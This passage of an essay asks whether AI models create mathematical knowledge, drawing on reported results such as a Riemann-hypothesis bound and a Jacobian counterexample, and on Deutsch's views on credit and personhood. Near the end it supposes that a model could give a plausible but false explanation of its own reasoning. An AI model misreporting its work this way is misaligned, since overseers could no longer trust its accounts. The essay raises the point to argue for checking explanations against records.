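People supplied the problem. Keller posed it, and Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge thanked the mathematician Akhil Mathew for suggesting it. Monash Lens noted at the time that the prompt and the model's output were not public. Anthropic later disclosed in a footnote that the prompt included encouragement like that used in another project, on the Riemann hypothesis, about which the company published much more detail.

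The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that all the zeros of a certain function that determine the distribution of prime numbers lie on one line. According to Anthropic, Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt a proof. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, instances of the model that work on separate parts of a task. Two developed the key ideas with suggestions from 13 others, 30 developed no new ideas, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper.

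The attempt raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Sumner set the task but otherwise contributed little more than messages such as "keep going". The attempt did not prove the hypothesis, which Alpöge and internal Claude models proved in November.

This closely resembles conjecture and criticism. The subagents proposed ideas, looked for counterexamples, ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. Unlike the gorillas with disabled thumbs, the system gave up methods that did not work.

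The model proved the new bound by combining earlier results in a way nobody had before. The bound depends on a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri and on more recent work by several other mathematicians, so a sceptic could say that the model only recombined human ideas. But mathematicians also build on published work. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer gives another example of a model reusing ideas: a favourite trick, and two papers that used it, appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. Sauer still called the solutions "deeply creative".

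Deutsch's test for genes can help divide the credit. The result would probably have been much the same if someone else had typed Sumner's encouragement, but almost any other set of weights would have produced no result, so the specific content of the weights made a difference. It is reasonable to say that the model produced this knowledge, from a problem and earlier results that people supplied. The same is probably true of the Jacobian counterexample, though less has been published about it.

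Institutions have not decided how to share such credit. The news feed *Math*, from AIAIAI.FYI, reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute does not yet know who should get its million-dollar prize for the Riemann hypothesis, because the rules predate AI. The Oxford mathematician András Juhász argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the aim should be to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether the discoveries come from humans, AI or both.

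### Choosing a problem and explaining the answer

Deutsch could reply that solving a stated problem is different from choosing one. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), AI's greatest mathematical successes as of August had been answers to questions that Paul Erdős posed in the twentieth century. Buzzard told Fortune that attempts to get machines to ask questions had produced only questions that were boring or had obvious answers. He pointed out that the Riemann hypothesis is named after the person who posed it.

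Later results fit the same pattern. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results, including complete and partial solutions. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000 open problems to its model. Almost every result came from one agent and one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), so the agent had no part in choosing the problem.

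The work on the Riemann hypothesis is a partial exception, because Sumner had not asked for a better bound on the share of zeros. The model switched from the assigned problem to one it could make progress on, as human researchers often do. But the new problem was already well known and closely related to the old one.

Another possible reply is that a result is not an explanation. Mathew said that one can check that the Jacobian counterexample is correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, complain that the AI gave no explanation. They explain why certain combinations of variables appear in the formula, but not why it has the coefficients it does. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that mathematics produces clarity and understanding rather than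 theorems by themselves.

Mathematicians later found much of an explanation. Tao starts from the fact that a cubic polynomial such as (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) splits into a linear factor and a quadratic factor in three ways, since any of the brackets can be the linear one. Three different pairs of factors therefore multiply to give the same cubic. But if the factors have no root in common, a small change to the cubic leaves it clear which root belongs to the linear factor. With suitable scaling, one can then reverse the multiplication locally but not globally, as the counterexample requires. Finally, Tao proves by calculation that a certain set of these pairs is equivalent to three-dimensional space, though he has no completely satisfactory geometric reason for it. He also used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and check some of the calculations, so even the explanation was not purely human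 work.

This reply works better for a bare formula or a counterexample than for a general proof, which gives reasons why a statement holds in every case. According to Leech and colleagues, most of OpenAI's 372 results are general proofs and only 78, or 21 per cent, are counterexamples, so the reply works less well for most of them.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, judges that the leading AI systems now surpass humans at finding solutions to open problems in mathematics. But a proof can be correct without giving people much insight. Buzzard describes understanding a result as making it fit in your brain, so well that you could reconstruct it from the idea. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 papers could do many further things with them, some of practical value. He treats that understanding as still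 to come, and notes that people could also leave it to AI models. If Deutsch is right that human understanding has no limit, nothing in these proofs is permanently beyond mathematicians.

The sociologist of science Collins makes a related argument in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*. Collins accepts that computers can make discoveries, such as solutions to mathematical problems, in closed spaces, where the rules or data are fixed. But scientists at the frontier have to agree on what counts as data and invent language for problems that nobody foresaw, which Collins thinks requires belonging to their community. If so, success in mathematics may not carry over to the quantum gravity problem that Altman had in mind.

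None of these arguments shows that models cannot create knowledge in constructor theory's sense. Natural selection does not choose its problems, explain its results or take part in a scientific community, yet Deutsch credits it with creating all the knowledge in genes. To be consistent, he would have to limit these arguments to explanatory knowledge.

He could instead compare the model to a gene, which holds knowledge that a larger process created. The creator would then be the whole system of developers, training software and human text. The comparison fits the knowledge that training puts into the weights, but it fits the new bound on the zeros less well. The ideas behind that bound emerged after training, while the model was proposing and rejecting them, whereas a genome does not test new genes by itself.

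### Three separate claims

Arguments about AI and knowledge often conflate the claims that a model contains knowledge, that it produces knowledge, and that it is a person in Deutsch's sense. Evidence for one claim may not support the others, since a book contains knowledge without producing any, and natural selection produces knowledge but is not a person.

Whether a model contains knowledge depends on which parts of its weights help keep themselves in existence, and in what environment. A mathematical result is only indirect evidence of this. Lander and Parkin's program found a lasting counterexample by simple search, so a valuable output does not prove that the system that produced it contained much knowledge. The Jacobian counterexample is better evidence, because a simple search would almost certainly have failed to find it.

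The case that models produce knowledge is strong, at least in mathematics. Their results are new, people keep them because they withstand checking, and the content of the models' weights helped produce them. These results also count against Deutsch's claim in a 2019 essay that all the effort that had ever made AI more capable had gone into narrowing its range of possible "thoughts". Developers have since improved language models that use the same weights to prove theorems, write programs and discuss history.

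For Deutsch, the claim that a model is a person has moral consequences. He argues that an AGI should have full human rights, and that building one that was compelled to play chess would be as immoral as raising a child without the capacity to choose a path in life. He thinks existing AI cannot be harmed by having a fixed goal. The mathematical results do little to change this, because a program that solves whatever problem people give it is still obedient, however capable it is.

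It is also unclear what evidence would change this view. Deutsch points out that testing for disobedience is paradoxical, because a student who disobeys in a disobedience lesson is doing what the teacher asked. Similarly, if a developer rewarded a model for choosing its own problems, choosing them would become another trained objective.

Altman's test relies on the model's explanation of why it chose its problem, but a model trained on scientists' memoirs could write a plausible explanation even if it were false. Researchers would have to compare the explanation with a record of what the model did. Anthropic published detailed transcripts of the work on the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues found prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of OpenAI's 372 results, and they object to OpenAI calling these summaries "reasoning traces".
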